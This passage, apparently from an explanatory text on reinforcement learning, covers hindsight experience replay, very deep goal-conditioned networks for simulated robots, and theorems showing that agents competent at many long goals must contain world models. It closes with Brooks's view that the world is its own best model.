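In 2017, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced a remedy, hindsight experience replay. The program stores the attempt and replays it as if the goal had been D. The last step, from C to D, then has an error of 1, so a learning rate of 0.5 raises the value of C for goal D to 0.5. When the program replays the attempt again, the step from B to C has an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Value spreads backwards as it did from the food tray to the lever, even though the agent never reached the goal it was given.

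The reward here is only for arriving somewhere. The successor representation is also learned from visits, but it is based on one usual way of behaving, while V(s,g) is based on the agent trying to reach g. In the earlier two-door example, where the neglected end suddenly became valuable, a goal-conditioned agent would already have a value for reaching that end by the right door.

Something other than the network still has to supply the goal. If F stops being worth reaching, the network keeps outputting good directions to F until its input changes. For the students who learned from fractals, an instruction supplied the goal.

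### Very deep networks and goals they never practised

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant", a humanoid and an arm, to reach whatever goal the program set. The robots learned without demonstrations or external rewards.

Their method has an actor and a critic. The critic uses one network to turn the current situation and action into a list of numbers, and another to turn the goal into a second list. Training brings the two lists closer together if the robot reached the goal state later in the same run, and moves them apart if the goal state comes from a different run. The critic therefore doesn't learn from temporal-difference errors. As in relabelling, every later state of a run serves as a goal the robot reached. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic places close to the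 goal.

Networks for such tasks usually have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues increased the number from 4 to as many as 64, and to 1,024 in the hardest maze. The time the robots spent near the goal rose two- to fivefold on the arm tasks, more than twentyfold in long mazes and more than fiftyfold on some humanoid tasks. Much of the improvement came in sudden jumps. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target. With 16, it walked to the target upright, and with 256, it learned to vault over a maze wall.

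The shallow networks' values reflected straight-line distance rather than travel time, a mistake that squares A and F illustrate. In a maze where the ant had to start by moving away from the goal, the 4-layer critic gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. The 64-layer critic's values followed the path through the maze. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this mistake as a fundamental bottleneck in learning such values.

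The researchers trained the ant in a U-shaped maze only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested it on more distant goals. The 4-layer network reached only the nearest of these, 4 units away, while the 64-layer network sometimes reached the farthest, evidently by combining short trips into a longer one.

Depth did not help in every setting. It brought little or no gain when the network learned from a fixed set of recordings instead of its own attempts. A deep network that learned only from a shallow network's attempts did about as badly as another shallow network, because the attempts covered too little of the maze. Methods that learned from temporal-difference errors gained nothing from extra layers or got worse. The critic that benefited from depth had learned which states follow from which, without predicting reward in the usual sense.

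But temporal-difference learning has an advantage when the agent must combine separate recordings. Suppose one recording runs from A to C and another from C to E. Neither shows that A leads to E, so picking goals from later in the same recording never pairs A with the goal E. A temporal-difference learner can pass value from E back to C in the second recording, and from C back to A in the first. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a subgoal-planning method on tasks of this kind. The method beat policies without subgoals on most of them, but value-based methods did better in some mazes, probably because they can pass information about the goal between recordings.

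Subgoals help here. *MSPR* (2026) compares methods on five such tasks. HIQL, which chooses a subgoal and then the actions to reach it, averaged 87 out of 100 when given the robot's exact state and 57 when given only images. The best method without subgoals averaged 61 with the exact state and 49 with images. So even HIQL is far from being able to reach every goal it might be given.

### Learning an agent's model from its choices

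*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if these agents are good enough at a wide enough range of goals, they must have learned a model of what their actions lead to, even though nobody gave them one. The paper defines a world model as an estimate, for every situation and action, of how likely each next situation is.

They describe an agent's competence with two numbers. The goal depth, n, is the largest number of subgoals the agent can be asked to achieve in order. Fetching a key, opening a door and going through it has a depth of 3. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as a maintenance robot either repairing a machine step by step or finding an engineer. The failure rate, δ (delta), compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least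 60 per cent of the time.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain situation leads to a certain next situation. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate of P from the agent's policy alone, with an error no larger than

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a probability of 0.5, the numerator is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. With n = 51 and δ = 0, the denominator is 50, so the error is at most √0.01 = 0.10.

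| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error when P is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 201 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The agent in the last row may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but its policy still has to contain a fairly good model, because its goals are so long.

The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a door opens on 30 per cent of pushes, and the agent will push it ten times. Before the first push, it must press either a green button, which sets the goal of the door opening at most k times, or a red button, which sets the goal of it opening more than k times. The experimenter repeats the offer with different values of k and records only which button the agent would press.

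| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green |

The best agent switches to green at k = 3, so the experimenter estimates the probability as 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may press the worse button as long as that button's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate would be from 0.2 to 0.4. More pushes give a finer scale. Each push adds two subgoals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the button adds one more, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21.

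By repeating this for every situation, action and result, the experimenter can recover the whole model. The proof assumes that the agent can see its full situation and doesn't choose at random. It also assumes that the world is finite, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any situation to any other.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals at a depth setting of 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Because these agents were built to learn a model and plan with it, the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model but gives no evidence about what agents learn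 from model-free training.

### Choices and values for the next step

An agent competent only at immediate goals need not reveal any such model. Suppose it only has to choose which of two doors is more likely to open on the next push. If it correctly chooses the left one, the doors might open 90 and 10 per cent of the time, or 2 and 1 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices between immediate goals put no limit on any single probability. The longer goals do limit it, because they make the agent compare a door's chance of opening with a number set by k instead of with another door's chance.

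An agent's value estimates can reveal more about its world model than its choices do. Suppose the goal is to have the left door open on the next step, and success is worth 1. The value of pushing the door is then the probability that it will open. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* They prove that if an agent's memory contains enough information to estimate the values of a rich enough set of one-step goals, it also contains enough to approximately reconstruct what each action leads to.

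This suggests a direct way for reward prediction errors to teach a world model. A single value combines everything that might follow from an action. If the agent instead treats each possible result as a goal and learns a separate value for it, the values together make up the model. The learning rule is the same, but the agent needs a reward signal for every result, including those nobody wants.

### Hidden facts and agents that choose by chance

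Real agents usually can't see everything that matters. Yamin and colleagues built a small world in which a corridor ends at a fork and the goal is at the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half of the episodes, the controls for up and down are swapped, and the agent isn't told. The right action at the fork depends on whether the controls are swapped, which the agent can learn only by trying one of them and remembering the result.

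An agent without memory reached the goal in 19 per cent of tests, worse than the 50 per cent it could have got by picking an arm and sticking to it. An agent that could remember its last few steps succeeded in 88 per cent. When agents with memory first reached the fork, the researchers could not tell from the agents' internal activity whether the controls were swapped. After the agents had tried an arm and come back, a simple probe was right about this at least 97 per cent of the time. Using the memory of one recurrent network, the researchers predicted the next square at the fork with an error rate of 17 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when they ignored the memory.

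*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see their full situation and to agents that choose partly at random. For agents that choose partly at random, the failure rate has to be below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose a button would pick the better one half the time. It would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

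The extension to hidden situations is surprising because it holds even if every place looks the same to the agent. It holds because the goals have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually push the door ten times, perhaps without knowing it. Only its first choice requires knowledge of how often the door opens. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. The result also depends on defining goals by what really happens. If a goal concerned only what the agent observes, and everything looked the same, the agent could be perfect without knowing anything about the world.

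Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals, with only two alternatives, are enough. The original goals allow for every order in which the door might open and stay shut. A simpler goal might let the agent choose between the door opening on the next push and the door staying shut three times in a row. For the same door, the chances are 30 and 34 per cent, so the best agent chooses the second. If the door has to stay shut four times, that chance falls to 24 per cent and the agent chooses the first. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the door's chance of opening on each push is between about 28 and 32 per cent.

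### Containing a model without planning

The theorem concerns the information in a policy, not how the agent uses it. Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown that the agent plans. In principle, an agent could have a table that listed the right button for every either-or goal. The experimenter could work out the door's probability from the table, even though the agent would only be looking up answers.

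Such a table would soon become impossibly large, since the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth. A capable agent of limited size must therefore produce its answers more compactly, and computing them from a model is an obvious candidate. This makes planning likely, but to show that an agent plans, researchers have to look inside it and change the plan, as they did with the Sokoban network.

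That network contains part of a world model, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because the theorem applies only to agents that are competent at many goals, and the network has one goal and can't be given another. Even very capable agents may not meet the theorem's standard everywhere. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove this for any imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and present situation. For any fixed failure rate below 1, there is a goal deep enough that the agent will fail at it more often than that.

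They propose checking an agent's model one transition at a time. In a maze of 625 squares, they identified the transitions where an agent's choices implied accurate probabilities. When they put a key and a door at such places, the agent fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly perfect route. When they put a pen and paper at places that had failed the check, it often got stuck going in circles. A practical drawback is that the examiner must already know the true probabilities or have good estimates of them. Lu and colleagues show that when an agent performs badly, its behaviour can't establish what model it has, because the same behaviour can look competent under a false model.

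### Using the world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that agents don't need internal models because the world is its own best model. A robot that can sense a wall doesn't have to remember or predict where the wall is. On this view, all intelligent behaviour can come from a loop of sensing and acting. A program that solves mazes by following the right-hand wall is a simple example.

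Model-free systems later learned a wide range of tasks, which seemed to support Brooks. Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that there is no model-free path to general agents. That is right if "model-free" means that the finished agent contains no information about the results of its actions. If the term describes only how the agent learned, as it does for the Sokoban network, the theorem doesn't rule out such a path. Similarly, Zhu (2026) writes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that learning a policy doesn't have to involve an explicit model, but acting well often requires the agent to capture relevant parts of the world implicitly.

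Brooks's view still holds for agents with narrow or immediate goals. It also holds for much of what a general agent does. For example, someone who has planned a route through town can look out for kerbs and puddles on the way. The view fails when an agent has to commit to a choice before it can get feedback from the world. The agent at the door must press green or red before the first push, so sensing the door can't help it choose. It could practise on the door beforehand if the rules allowed, but it would then be estimating how often the door opens.
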